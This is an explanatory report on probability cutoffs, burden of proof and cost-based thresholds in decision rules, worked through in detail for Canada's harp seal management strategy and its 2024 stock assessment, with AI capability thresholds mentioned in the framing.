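# Acting on the probability that a threshold has been crossed: Canada's harp seal rule and AI capability thresholds

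## How a reference level and a probability cutoff make a decision rule

Fisheries managers, doctors and regulators often have to act on whether a quantity has passed a set level, even though nobody can measure it exactly. Canada's fisheries department cannot count every harp seal, so it estimates their number from surveys and a population model, with a margin of error. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, because their tests may not settle whether a model has reached one. A decision rule for such cases specifies in advance which level matters, how probable a crossing must be to trigger action, and what that action is.

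Fisheries bodies have written down many rules of this kind as part of their "precautionary approach". The approach goes back to Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The standard guide for fisheries is *Precautionary approach to capture fisheries* (1995), which experts drafted for the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). FAO defines a decision rule as a specification of how actions agreed beforehand will depend on the estimated state of a resource.

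### The parts of a rule

One Canadian seal management rule combines a reference level with a probability cutoff. Catches from a healthy stock must leave an 80% probability that the stock will stay above 70% of a reference abundance for at least 15 years, according to *Review of the Atlantic Seal Management Strategy Precautionary Approach Framework* (Lang, den Heyer and colleagues, 2025).

Canada's harp seal rule accepts a catch only if the number of seals has at least an 80% probability of staying above a reference level, set at 70% of the reference abundance, over a 15-year time horizon. The 80% is the probability cutoff, the probability a result must reach before managers treat it as established. The burden of proof is on showing that a catch is probably safe. If the probability is below the cutoff, managers respond by reducing the catch.

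A five-year forecast horizon would miss most of the damage from a quota that was too high, because hunters take mostly seals born that year, which need four to six years to join the breeding population, and surveys come only every four or five years. A rule also doesn't work unless it states its horizon. For seals below half of the reference abundance, the Canadian strategy called for a 95% probability of recovery within a specified period, but Lang and colleagues point out that nobody ever specified the period. A stock that needed a century to recover could have met that requirement.

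Decision rules sometimes express probability cutoffs in words. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *A fishery decision-making framework incorporating the precautionary approach* translates a "low" tolerance for decline into a probability between 5% and 25%, and a "very low" one into less than 5%. A footnote limits the scale to quantifiable risk. The same limit applies to every cutoff, because a probability such as 80% depends on a particular model and particular data, and doesn't account for anything the modelers left out.

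### The cutoff as a percentile

Let X be the uncertain quantity, R the reference level and c the cutoff. If the danger lies below R, as it does with seals, the rule is to act when the probability that X is below R is at least c.

An estimate with its error is a spread of possible values, and the 80th percentile is the value with 80% of the probability beneath it. If at least 80% of the probability lies below R, the 80th percentile cannot be above R. If the 80th percentile is at or below R, at least 80% of the probability lies below R. The same holds for any cutoff, so for a continuous distribution

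P(X < R) ≥ c exactly when q(c) ≤ R,

where q(c) is the percentile that corresponds to c. A manager who wants 80% proof of a crossing compares the 80th percentile of the estimate with R. One who acts at 20% compares the 20th percentile, and one who acts at 50% compares the median. Where the danger lies above the level, as with AI ability, the percentiles swap ends: a 20% cutoff means acting once the 80th percentile reaches R.

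Some rules are stated only as percentiles. The US limit on human-caused deaths of marine mammals is calculated from the 20th percentile of the population estimate, which the true population has an 80% probability of exceeding. The International Whaling Commission sets the catch limit for baleen whales near the 40th percentile of the limits its calculation produces, according to *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*.

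Since only the comparison between a percentile and R matters, a manager can move either one. Suppose the logarithm of X follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and call the median, or best estimate, m. The percentile for cutoff c is then m·exp(zσ), where z is the matching point on the standard bell curve (0.84 for 80%, 0 for 50%, −0.84 for 20%). The condition for acting becomes

m ≤ R·exp(−zσ).

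The right-hand side is a new reference level, for use with the best estimate alone. With R at 100 it takes these values:

| Act if the probability of being below 100 is at least | Same as acting when the best estimate is below (σ = 0.2) | Same as acting when the best estimate is below (σ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 139 | 193 |
| 20% | 118 | 140 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 85 | 71 |
| 95% | 72 | 52 |

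The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) builds a probability cutoff into its reference level. According to Magnusson's *Bpa*, a manual page for fisheries software, ICES multiplies the limit by exp(1.645σ), so that a stock estimated to be above the product has at least a 95% probability of being above the limit. In a comparison by the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), precautionary reference points like this one generally mark where the probability of breaching a limit rises above 5% to 20%.

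A fixed level can replace the probability cutoff exactly for only one value of σ. Suppose a manager replaced the 20% cutoff with a fixed level of 118, then lost half the survey budget, and σ doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. Keeping the level at 118 would then be equivalent to using a 34% cutoff. The choice of cutoff hardly matters when the data are very good. At σ = 0.02, the 20% and 80% cutoffs correspond to levels of 102 and 98. Setting the reference level is a job for biologists, because it depends on where serious harm begins, but whoever is accountable for the consequences should choose the cutoff, because it determines which mistake to risk. In practice, these judgments are not fully separate. Fisheries and Oceans Canada advises managers to set the upper reference level further from the limit the less certain it is that the limit marks serious harm.

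### Proof of safety and proof of danger

FAO distinguishes the burden of proof (the responsibility for providing evidence) from the standard of proof (the criteria for judging that evidence). In a numerical rule, the cutoff is the standard, and the burden depends on which outcome the cutoff applies to, so two rules with the same cutoff can place the burden on opposite sides.

Under a proof-of-safety rule with an 80% cutoff, hunting continues only while the stock has at least an 80% probability of being above R, so managers step in once the probability of being below R exceeds 20%. Under a proof-of-danger rule with the same cutoff, they step in only when the probability of being below R reaches 80%. With R at 100 and σ at 0.2, managers step in when the best estimate falls to 118 under proof of safety, but not until it falls to 85 under proof of danger. If the best estimate is 100, a manager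 following proof of safety cuts the catch and one following proof of danger leaves it unchanged, though both can truthfully cite an 80% standard.

Greater uncertainty widens the gap between the two triggers. Doubling σ raises the proof-of-safety trigger from 118 to 140 and lowers the proof-of-danger trigger from 85 to 71. Poor data therefore lead to earlier action under proof of safety and later action under proof of danger, and that delay is hard to reconcile with Principle 15.

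Canada's seal framework, as Lang and colleagues would revise it, uses both kinds of rule. Quotas require proof of safety. For rebuilding plans, they recommend requiring proof of danger, so officials should start drafting a plan once there is an 80% probability that the stock has fallen to 50% of the reference abundance or lower. The 50% level partly offsets the demanding cutoff because it is above the 30% limit, below which scientists fear serious harm. If σ is 0.2, officials would start drafting when the probability that the stock was below 30% was only about 4%. If σ is 0.4, that probability would already be about 33%.

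### Crossed now, crossed by a date, and harm

A probability cutoff means little unless it specifies the event it applies to. It is easy to confuse the quantity being past the threshold now with its passing the threshold by some date, or with harm following.

Canadian policy classifies a stock as at or below its limit when the probability of that exceeds 50% in the latest year of the estimate. The seal quota rule covers the next 15 years. The period can matter as much as the percentage. If a stock has a 5% chance of falling below a limit in any single year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such year in 15 is 54%. If one persistent cause determines the outcome in all 15 years, the chance stays at 5%. Animal populations fall somewhere between these cases, because a stock that is low this year will probably be low next year. Stockholm University's *ICES headline advice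 does not suffice for sustainable fisheries* cautions against confusing the 5% cap that ICES applies to any single year of its long-term simulations with a separate 5% probability in the legal text.

The probability of harm is the probability of a crossing times the probability of harm given a crossing, plus the probability that harm occurs without a crossing. If a crossing is 60% probable and leads to harm one time in twenty, and there is no other source of harm, the probability of harm is 3%. A 20% cutoff would then call for action if it applied to the probability of a crossing, but not if it applied to the probability of harm.

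In medicine, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) draw this distinction in *The threshold model revisited*, separating the probability that a patient has a disease from the probability that the patient will suffer the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. Suppose a drug seriously harms 1% of the people who take it and halves the risk of an equally serious event that strikes 10% of untreated patients with the disease. By their formulas, a doctor should treat when the disease is more than 20% probable. If the disease is certain and only the event is in doubt, the doctor should treat when the event is more than 2% probable. The two cutoffs express the same decision on different scales, because 2% is 20% of 10%. Using one scale's cutoff on the other would be wrong by a factor of ten in this example. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that a rule that already uses the probability of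 the bad outcome must not count that probability again in the size of the loss.

The word "risk" adds to the confusion because agencies define it differently. FAO uses it to mean the probability of something undesirable, and recommends the term "expected loss" for technical work in decision theory. Fisheries and Oceans Canada uses "risk" to mean probability and severity together.

### What a cutoff implies about costs

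FAO says the standard of proof should match the potential risk to the resource and also take the expected benefits of fishing into account. It rejects both the assumption that fishing is harmless until proven otherwise and a ban on all fishing until every impact is shown to be negligible. A short calculation can express that standard of proof as a number.

Let p be the probability that the quantity is past the threshold. Acting when it is not past the threshold is a false alarm, which costs F. Failing to act when it is past the threshold is a miss, which costs M. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of not acting is pM. Acting is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

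p > F/(F + M).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a standard source for this result, derives it for computer programs that sort cases into two classes. The classic medical formula, which Djulbegovic and colleagues write as 1/(1 + B/H), is equivalent. B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient (M here), and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one (F here).

The best cutoff depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false alarm (F) to the harm from a miss (M), so any cutoff c implies a ratio F/M of c/(1 − c). Requiring 80% proof of a crossing before acting makes sense only if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. At 95% proof, the ratio is 19 to 1. A rule that requires 80% proof of safety amounts to acting at a 20% probability of a crossing, which makes sense if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. An official who demands 80% proof of a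 collapse before cutting quotas, but also believes a collapse would be far worse than a lost hunting season, is inconsistent unless the reference level is set high enough to compensate. It can be reasonable to act on the less probable possibility, as in Elkan's example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Elkan insists on measuring all costs from one baseline, so F is the extra cost of acting when there was no crossing, and M is the extra cost of not acting when there was one. Neither includes losses that would happen whether or not anyone acted. If a crossing causes a loss of 90, a false alarm costs 10 and action would prevent the whole loss, the cutoff is 10%. If action would prevent only half of the loss, M falls to 45 and the cutoff rises to 18%, so a less effective remedy requires stronger evidence of a crossing.

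The formula also treats every miss as equally harmful, which is often wrong. A seal stock at 69% of the reference abundance and one at 20% are both below the 70% level, but the second is in far worse condition. Some US fisheries rules have managers choose an acceptable probability of exceeding the true overfishing limit. *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* raises the related objection that this choice alone does not give enough information about all the risks of a rule. When the size of the harm varies widely, managers need the expected harm, which is the probability of each possible outcome times the size of its harm, added up over all outcomes.

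Managers can also wait and collect more evidence. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) replaced the single cutoff with two. The doctor withholds treatment below a "testing" threshold, treats without testing above a "test-treatment" threshold, and, in between, tests and follows the result. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is, as well as on the treatment. In an example from the National Academies Press, the probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at 50% would therefore treat after either result. Likewise, a new seal survey or another round of AI tests is useful for the decision only if some possible result would move p across the cutoff.

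## How Canada's harp seal rule works and what the 2024 assessment found

Northwest Atlantic harp seals spend the summer in the Arctic. In late winter they give birth on the pack ice in the Gulf of St. Lawrence or at "the Front", off southern Labrador and northeastern Newfoundland. Commercial hunters in Atlantic Canada mostly kill seals less than a year old, while subsistence hunters in Greenland and Arctic Canada mostly kill older ones. Fishing gear also kills some by accident. Canada's scientists advise on catches for Atlantic Canada only, so they have to make assumptions about the other deaths.

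### From a constant population to a precautionary rule

The seals became much scarcer in the 1950s and 1960s, and Canada introduced quotas in 1971 to let them recover. Managers later aimed for a "replacement yield", the catch that would hold the population constant over a chosen period. That method has no margin for error, so if scientists are as likely to overestimate the yield as to underestimate it, a quota set at their estimate has an even chance of causing a decline.

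Lang and colleagues recount that in 2001 the Eminent Panel on Seal Management, an expert group, concluded that this approach could not reliably prevent a decline if hunters took the full quota every year. The panel suggested benchmarks with responses agreed in advance. Canada's fisheries department drafted such a system, consulted the industry at a forum in St. John's in 2002, and adopted it in 2003 as the Atlantic Seal Management Strategy. It was the first precautionary framework for any Canadian fishery. ICES, Norway and Russia later adopted the same general framework for seals in the Northeast Atlantic.

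Catches did not fall at first under the strategy. The plan for 2003 to 2005 allowed 975,000 harp seals to be taken over three years, and its drafters expected the population to fall to about 4.7 million by 2006, according to Greenpeace's critique *The Canadian Seal Hunt* (2005). *Abundance Estimate of Northwest Atlantic Harp Seals, Pagophilus groenlandicus, and Harvest Advice* (Van de Walle, Tinker and colleagues, 2025) lists catches totalling 979,000 for those years. The 366,000 seals taken in 2004 were the largest Atlantic Canadian catch since 1956. The strategy permitted a planned decline as long as the stock stayed above its upper reference level, then about 3.85 million.

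### The three zones

The strategy sorts stocks into three zones by comparing them with a reference abundance. A stock is in the Healthy Zone if it is above the precautionary reference point (PRP), which is 70% of the reference abundance. It is in the Critical Zone, where scientists fear serious harm, if it is below the limit reference point (LRP), which is 30%. The Cautious Zone lies between these points and has to be wide enough for managers to notice a decline, cut catches and see the cuts take effect before the stock reaches the LRP.

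Each zone has a harvest control rule, a rule agreed in advance for setting catches:

- In the Healthy Zone, catches must leave an 80% probability that the stock will stay above the PRP for 15 years.
- In the upper part of the Cautious Zone, from 70% down to 50%, the 2003 strategy required an 80% probability of getting back above the PRP within 10 years. Ten years is two survey cycles, the shortest time in which surveys could begin to detect a change.
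- In the lower part, from 50% down to 30%, the required probability of recovery rises to 95%.
- In the Critical Zone, managers must keep all killing by people as low as possible.

Lang and colleagues trace these percentages to the criteria that the International Union for Conservation of Nature and its Canadian counterpart use to classify species by how far they have declined. They were not derived from the biology of harp seals. Later reviews supported the 70% and 30% levels, but Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Limit Reference Points and Minimum Populations of Harp Seals (Pagophilus groenlandicus)* (2013) placed the 30% limit "at the low end of the possible values".

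The reference abundance was originally the largest population ever observed or estimated. It stood in for carrying capacity (K), the population the environment would support in the long run without hunting, which models in 2003 could not estimate. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Revised Atlantic Seal Management Strategy* (2025) recommends using K wherever a reliable estimate exists. It also recommends replacing the 10-year recovery period with 1.5 generations, about 30 years for harp seals. The new period would cover the whole Cautious Zone, which would give the 95% rule a deadline it has lacked. The department took the 1.5-generation figure from its general guidance on rebuilding fish stocks and had not yet run simulations to test whether it suits seals.

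### How the model estimates the number of seals

Survey crews photograph the pups on the ice from the air, and scientists use a model to estimate the rest of the population. Pup numbers alone would be misleading because the share of females that give birth varies so much from year to year. Among sampled females aged eight or older, 30 of 153 were pregnant in 2011 and 65 of 76 in 2014.

Van de Walle and colleagues use six kinds of data:

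- 14 estimates of pup numbers between 1951 and 2022
- pregnancy rates by age, from 4,417 samples collected since 1952
- the ages of seals sampled since 1979, which scientists read from growth layers in the teeth
- deaths from the three hunts and from fishing gear
- an index of ice cover at the breeding sites
- a climate index that combines ten measures, such as sea temperature and iceberg counts

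The model has to reproduce the first four. The ice and climate indexes help explain why survival and births vary from year to year.

The model starts with a population in the early 1950s and moves it forward one year at a time, in 36 age groups. For each year it calculates how many females of each age give birth and how many seals survive. Survival depends on "hazards", the death rates from separate causes, which add together. For a pup,

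probability of surviving the first year = exp(−(h_natural + h_ice + h_human)),

where h_human covers the hunts and fishing gear. The formula for older seals has no ice term. Crowding and warm years raise the natural hazard for pups and lower the birth rate.

Many combinations of birth rates, hazards and starting numbers fit the data about equally well. The team's software therefore draws thousands of combinations at random, drawing more often those that better fit the data and the team's prior assumptions. Statisticians call the result a posterior distribution. Each combination implies a population history, so the 2024 populations across these histories give an estimate and a 95% credible interval, the range that holds the true number with 95% probability if the model is right. To estimate K, the team runs the model forward without hunting until the population levels off.

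To test a possible quota, the team simulates the future 1,000 times for each catch level, from 1,000 to 500,000 seals a year, and for each of three mixes of young and older seals. Each simulation starts from a random draw from the posterior distribution. It uses the past ten years of records for deaths from the other hunts and from fishing gear. Ice and climate conditions come mostly from records after 1995, because the ecosystem changed in the early to mid-1990s. A catch satisfies the recovery rule if at least 800 of the 1,000 simulated populations are above the PRP in the final year.

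The estimate of K, by contrast, gives equal weight to conditions since the 1950s, including some cold decades that were good for seals. The simulated populations therefore have to reach a target that reflects a climate better for seals than the one in the simulations.

### The 2024 estimate

About 4.4 million harp seals were alive in 2024, with a 95% credible interval of 3.65 to 5.35 million, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Assessment of Northwest Atlantic Harp Seals (Pagophilus groenlandicus) in 2024* (2025). The population peaked at 7.5 million in 1998, was fairly stable from 2009 to 2019, and then fell by about 4.7% a year from 5.6 million. The 2022 survey found 614,100 pups, the fewest since 1994. The department attributes the decline to poor ice, changing climate conditions and crowding, all of which kill pups, along with the killing of older seals in the Greenland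 hunt and an aging population.

Under the revised strategy, K is 6.9 million, which puts the PRP at 4.8 million and the LRP at 2.1 million. The stock is therefore at about 65% of K, in the upper part of the Cautious Zone, and has an 80% probability of being below the PRP. (With the 2003 reference abundance, the probability is 96%.)

The 80% seems to have been calculated as if the PRP were known exactly. If the logarithm of the population follows a bell curve that matches the published interval, the probability that the population is below exactly 4.8 million is 80%. But K is uncertain, so the PRP is too, with a 95% credible interval of 3.69 to 5.94 million. If the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, allowing for both would lower the probability to roughly two in three. It would be higher than that if the errors tended to be in the same direction, which is plausible because both estimates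 come from the same model.

The model also failed part of a check in which Van de Walle and colleagues compared artificial data it generated with the real data. Pregnancy rates and ages passed, but the pup surveys failed, with a statistic of 0.96 when it should have been between 0.05 and 0.95. Three observations also had too much influence on the fit. When the team tripled the assumed error variance of the pup surveys, the excessive influence disappeared and most of the model's parameters barely changed, so the team kept the original version. This result is reassuring about the parameters but less so about the 80% probability, which would move toward 50% if less precise surveys widened the interval around 4.4 million.

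The team noticed a pattern in the results that matters more than the narrow miss on one statistic. Between surveys, the model often predicted a rise in pup numbers that did not appear in the next survey, and its estimate then dropped to match the new count. The 2024 estimate is for two years after the latest survey, so if the pattern has continued, 4.4 million is more likely to be too high than too low.

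The assumption with the largest effect is that 25% of the seals killed in Greenland since 1984 were in their first year. Nobody knows the true share for those years, so the team uses the average for 1980 to 1984. The 2024 population would be 2.9 million if the true share were zero and 4.9 million if it were 40%. The lower figure is far outside the credible interval, so the interval understates the uncertainty. These totals do not translate directly into zones, because K would probably change as well.

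### What the 80% means

Probabilities appear in several places in Canadian seal management, and 80% has more than one meaning:

| Probability | Period | Role |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% that the stock stays above the PRP | 15 years | Limits catches in the Healthy Zone |
| At least 80% that the stock rises above the PRP | 10 years in the 2003 strategy, 1.5 generations in the revision | Limits catches in the upper part of the Cautious Zone |
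| At least 95% that the stock rises above the PRP | Unspecified in the 2003 strategy, 1.5 generations in the revision | Limits catches in the lower part of the Cautious Zone |
| 80% that the stock is at or below half of the reference abundance | Present | Starts work on a rebuilding plan (recommended in the revision) |
| More than 50% that the stock is at or below the LRP | Latest year of the estimate | Puts a stock in the Critical Zone under general department policy |
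| 80% that the stock was below the PRP | 2024 | None: it is a result |

The strategy sets no probability for entering the Cautious Zone. The revised version defines the zones by the reference points alone, and Van de Walle and colleagues apply the recovery rule whenever the current population is less than the PRP. The best estimate is 4.4 million, which is below the PRP of 4.8 million. According to the 2024 assessment, the stock has an 80% probability of being below the PRP and is "therefore" in the Cautious Zone, which is easy to misread as making 80% the requirement. The department drew the same conclusion, with the same "therefore", from the 96% figure. Any cutoff up to 80% would have put the stock in the Cautious Zone in 2024, so the result doesn't show which cutoff the department would use in a closer case. In 2013 too, Fisheries and Oceans Canada applied the 80% requirement to the effect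 of catches.

An 80% test for entering the Cautious Zone would also clash with the Healthy Zone rule. With an estimate as precise as the one for 2024, the probability of being below the PRP of 4.8 million reaches 20% when the best estimate falls to about 5.2 million. Below that, the stock no longer has an 80% probability of being above the PRP even in the current year, so no catch can satisfy the Healthy Zone rule unless the stock is growing. But the stock would not enter the Cautious Zone until the best estimate fell to about 4.4 million. Between 5.2 and 4.4 million, the Healthy Zone rule would forbid all hunting, and the recovery rule, which might allow some, would not yet apply. Comparing the best estimate with the PRP narrows this range to between 5.2 and 4.8 million but does not eliminate it.

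### Advice, quotas and catches

Under the 2003 version of the strategy, even stopping the Atlantic Canadian hunt entirely would not satisfy the recovery rule. Under the revised version, hunters there could take 253,000 seals a year from 2025 to 2029 if 95% of them were in their first year, 222,000 if 90% were, or 113,000 if half were. These figures imply that each older seal in the catch reduces the stock about as much as four young ones, partly because the model assumes hunters fail to retrieve half of the older seals they kill.

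Fisheries and Oceans Canada also calculated a limit under the US method, because American import rules may require one. It multiplied a cautious population estimate of about 4.1 million by 6% (half the maximum growth rate) and by a safety factor of 0.5, which gives 121,800 deaths a year from all human causes. Reported kills in 2023 totaled about 95,000. Adding the model's allowance for seals that hunters kill but never recover brings the total to about 147,000, which is over the limit. The Canadian rule would permit a much larger hunt, but it has a different goal. The US method aims for a 95% probability that the stock will be above its most productive level in 100 years.

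These are scientific recommendations, and the fisheries minister makes the final decision on a quota. The strategy's status was also unsettled. In March 2025 the department opened its summary of the assessment with results from the revised version but called the 2003 version "current" in the main text. Van de Walle and colleagues still described the revision as "proposed" in November 2025, and Lang and colleagues presented its changes as recommendations that December.

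A quota near the advised levels would have had little effect on the hunt at recent catch levels. Hunters in Atlantic Canada took about 43,000 seals in 2023, roughly a sixth of the highest advised catch, and averaged about 45,000 a year over the decade ending in 2023. Demand has limited the hunt before. After Europe banned the import of pelts from newborn pups in 1983, catches averaged 51,000 a year through 1995, although the quota was 186,000, according to Greenpeace. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Seal Fishery Re-Opening* (2025), the notice for the hunt that reopened on April 7, advised commercial sealers to make sure they had a buyer before setting out, and the department's *Seal Fishery Re-Opening* (2026) repeated the advice.

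### Objections from the industry and from opponents of the hunt

After nearly a decade under the strategy, the sealing industry and the department's managers complained that the reference levels kept changing. Each level is a percentage of an estimate, so it changes whenever scientists revise the estimate. The department first put the population for 2003 to 2005 at 5.3 to 5.7 million, then later revised it to about 7.3 million.

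The department's scientists replied that a fixed number would be worse, because a new model could then move a stock into another zone, and trigger cuts, without any change in the number of seals. A fixed number could also hide a decline. If managers had frozen the PRP at the 3.85 million of 2003, today's 4.4 million seals would count as healthy, even though the population has fallen by about 40% from its peak. The scientists did agree to keep the levels constant between major assessments. But percentages solve the problem only if a revision changes the population estimate and the reference abundance in the same proportion. Replacing the largest past population with K as the reference abundance lowered the PRP from 5.3 to 4.8 million without changing the estimated number of seals.

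Greenpeace wanted the government to suspend the commercial hunt immediately. One of its objections was that the department judged catches by the lower end of a 60% confidence interval instead of the usual 95%, which the group called a "questionable statistical manipulation". A 60% interval leaves 20% of the probability below its lower end, so this was equivalent to the strategy's 80% cutoff. Using a 95% interval would have required a 97.5% probability of safety. For 2006, the projected population was about 4.6 million at the lower end of the 60% interval, but 3.6 million at the lower end of the 95% interval, already below the PRP.

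Greenpeace saw no statistical justification for 60%, but there is none for 95% either, because the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. By the formula for the best cutoff, requiring an 80% probability that a catch is safe means treating a wrongly allowed catch as four times as bad as a wrongly forbidden one, and requiring 97.5% means treating it as 39 times as bad. Lang and colleagues explain that the 80% allows for uncertainty, which grows as time passes after a survey. That is a reason to have a margin, but it doesn't justify this particular size.

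Greenpeace's warning that surveys would be slow to detect overhunting has held up better. The group estimated that it could take 10 years to detect the effect and five more to confirm it. The department later began projecting the effects of catches over 15 years, which helps with planning but does not help surveys detect a decline sooner. Van de Walle and colleagues now say that heavy hunting of young seals from 1995 to 2008 contributed to the population having too many old females, which limits its ability to recover.

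Greenpeace also argued that scientists were guessing at how many seals hunters kill but do not recover. For the commercial hunt, the model still uses the rates that Greenpeace criticized, 5% for young seals and 50% for older ones. In the limited field studies that Greenpeace cited, hunters lost up to 10% of young seals and between 14% and 50% of older seals shot in the water, and far fewer on the ice. The model's rate for older seals is thus at the top of the observed range, while its rate for young seals, which make up most of the commercial catch, is in the middle.

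Greenpeace's last major complaint was that the forecasts assumed stable ice. The department has since added ice to its model, but its main advice still assumes that ice conditions will stay as they have been in recent years. It also tested a future in which the ice keeps shrinking, which reduces the highest advised catch from 253,000 to 208,000. Van de Walle and colleagues acknowledge that even this scenario may be optimistic, because it includes no worsening trend in the climate index and draws each year's conditions separately, which leaves out long runs of bad years. A 30-year recovery period that started in 2024 would end in 2054, and one projection the team cites suggests that the waters off Newfoundland and Labrador could have no ice by 2060.

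## What happens to the seal advice when the cutoff or the reference level changes

Canadian scientists applied two versions of the strategy to the same 2024 estimate of about 4.4 million harp seals. The 2003 version allowed no catch, and the revised version allowed up to 253,000 seals a year.

### The same seals under two versions of the strategy

The versions differ in more than the reference level:

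| | 2003 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Reference abundance | 7.52 million (largest past population) | 6.86 million (carrying capacity, K) |
| PRP, 70% of the reference abundance | 5.26 million | 4.80 million |
| Probability that the stock was below the PRP in 2024 | 96% | 80% |
| Time allowed for recovery | 10 years | 30 years |
| Required probability of recovery | 80% | 80% |
| Highest yearly catch that satisfies the rule | None (even zero fails) | 253,000 |

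The revision lowered the PRP and also tripled the time allowed for recovery. Van de Walle and colleagues attribute the larger catch to both changes, but they tested them only together, so their results don't show how much each one contributed.

A rough calculation suggests that the longer period mattered more. A catch passes the recovery rule when the 20th percentile of the projected populations reaches the PRP. In 2024 the 20th percentile was about 4.07 million. If the projections spread no wider over time, that percentile would have to grow at these yearly rates:

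| PRP | Recovery in 10 years | Recovery in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.26 million | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 4.80 million | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Extending the deadline alone cuts the required growth by about two-thirds, and lowering the PRP alone cuts it by about a third. These fractions are approximate. Projections spread wider over time, so the 30-year figures are too low. Growth also slows as a population nears K, so the stock might never reach 5.26 million under present conditions, however long the deadline. It would first have to reverse its decline, which averaged 4.7% a year from 2019 to 2024.

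A longer period loosens the rule only for a stock that is already below the PRP, because it gives the seals more time to grow back. It makes the rule stricter for a healthy stock, which has to stay above the PRP throughout. Stenson and Hammill (2011), in *Improving the Management of Atlantic Seals under the Precautionary Approach*, simulated a healthy stock over 30 years, with a new quota every five years. When each quota had to keep the stock above the PRP for only five years, the first quota was 700,000 seals a year, but by the last decade it had fallen to 40,000. When each quota had to keep the stock above the PRP for 20 years, the first was 400,000 and the last was 270,000. Hunters in the simulation also took more seals under the 20-year requirement, an average of 313,000 a year compared with 204,000.

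### Where the 80% and the 96% come from

One bell curve reproduces both probabilities. The calculations in this part and the next are approximations, not figures from the assessment. Suppose the logarithm of the population follows a bell curve with a median of 4.42 million seals and a standard deviation of 0.098. Its 95% interval runs from 3.65 to 5.36 million, almost exactly the published one. If the PRP is a known number R, then

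P(population < R) = Φ(ln(R/4.42)/0.098),

where R is in millions and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a point. A PRP of 4.80 million is 0.84 standard deviations above the median, which gives 80%. A PRP of 5.26 million is 1.78 standard deviations above it, which gives 96%. Lowering the PRP by 9% therefore took 16 percentage points off the probability without any change in the number of seals.

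But scientists have to estimate the PRP too. The K-based PRP has a 95% credible interval of 3.69 to 5.94 million, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.12 on the logarithmic scale. If its errors are independent of those in the population estimate, the variances add, and the combined standard deviation is √(0.098² + 0.12²), or about 0.155. The 80% probability then falls to between 65% and 70%, depending on whether the PRP's distribution is centered on the published 4.80 million or on 4.68 million, the interval's midpoint on the logarithmic scale.

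The PRP based on the largest past population has a much narrower interval, 4.77 to 5.84 million, and the same adjustment lowers the probability only from 96% to 94%. So the switch to K lowered the PRP and made it about twice as uncertain. If the errors instead had a correlation of about 0.6, the probability would return to 80%. Van de Walle's team could settle the question by comparing the population with K within each of its simulated histories.

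### The verdict under other cutoffs and burdens of proof

The strategy sets no probability for entering the Cautious Zone, but suppose it did. Managers could then require proof of danger (that the stock is below the PRP) before moving it into that zone, or proof of safety (that it is above) to keep it out. With the PRP treated as exact, the best estimates that would trigger the move, in millions of seals, are:

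| PRP | Cutoff | Proof of danger: Cautious below | Verdict for 2024 (4.42) | Proof of safety: Cautious below | Verdict for 2024 (4.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.26 | 50% | 5.26 | Cautious | 5.26 | Cautious |
| 5.26 | 80% | 4.84 | Cautious | 5.71 | Cautious |
| 5.26 | 95% | 4.48 | Cautious | 6.18 | Cautious |
| 4.80 | 50% | 4.80 | Cautious | 4.80 | Cautious |
| 4.80 | 80% | 4.42 | Cautious, on the line | 5.21 | Cautious |
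| 4.80 | 95% | 4.09 | Healthy | 5.64 | Cautious |

Eleven of the twelve rules put the stock in the Cautious Zone, but two of them would put it in the Healthy Zone if the PRP's own uncertainty were included and the errors were independent. The probability that the stock is below the PRP would drop to between 65% and 70% at the lower PRP, which doesn't meet the 80% proof-of-danger cutoff, and to 94% at the higher PRP, which doesn't meet the 95% cutoff. Half of the proof-of-danger rules would then classify the stock as Healthy, but every proof-of-safety rule would still classify it as Cautious.

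At a PRP of 4.80 million, an 80% probability that the stock is below the PRP requires a best estimate under about 4.42 million, and an 80% probability that it is above requires one over about 5.21 million. Between those figures, neither claim meets the 80% standard. At the recent rate of decline, the population would cross this range in about three and a half years. The 2024 assessment puts the 2019 population at 5.65 million, so on a steady decline the best estimate would have passed 5.21 million in late 2020 and 4.42 million in 2024. With a 95% cutoff, the range is twice as wide and would take almost seven years to cross. Since surveys happen every four or five years, the choice of which claim must be proved could delay action by one or two surveys.

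The model's assumption about the age of seals killed in Greenland can matter more than any of these choices. Van de Walle and colleagues found that the 2024 estimate could be anywhere from 2.9 to 4.9 million, depending on what share of those seals were in their first year. If K stayed at 6.86 million, the low figure would put the stock at 42% of K, where the recovery rule requires a 95% probability instead of 80%, and the high figure would put it just inside the Healthy Zone. K would probably change as well, so the two results may be closer together than this. A stricter cutoff offers little protection against this kind of error, because the model calculates every probability as if its assumption about Greenland were correct.

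### How much the allowed catch changes

Van de Walle and colleagues also tested a rule that has no reference level. It requires a 95% probability that the population will grow, on average, over the projection period. These are the largest yearly catches that satisfy each rule:

| Rule | Ice conditions | 95% young seals | 90% young seals | 50% young seals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 version | Recent or shrinking | None | None | None |
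| Revised version | Recent | 253,000 | 222,000 | 113,000 |
| Revised version | Shrinking | 208,000 | 181,000 | 90,000 |
| 95% probability of growth | Recent | 134,000 | 108,000 | 57,000 |
| 95% probability of growth | Shrinking | 87,000 | 79,000 | 40,000 |

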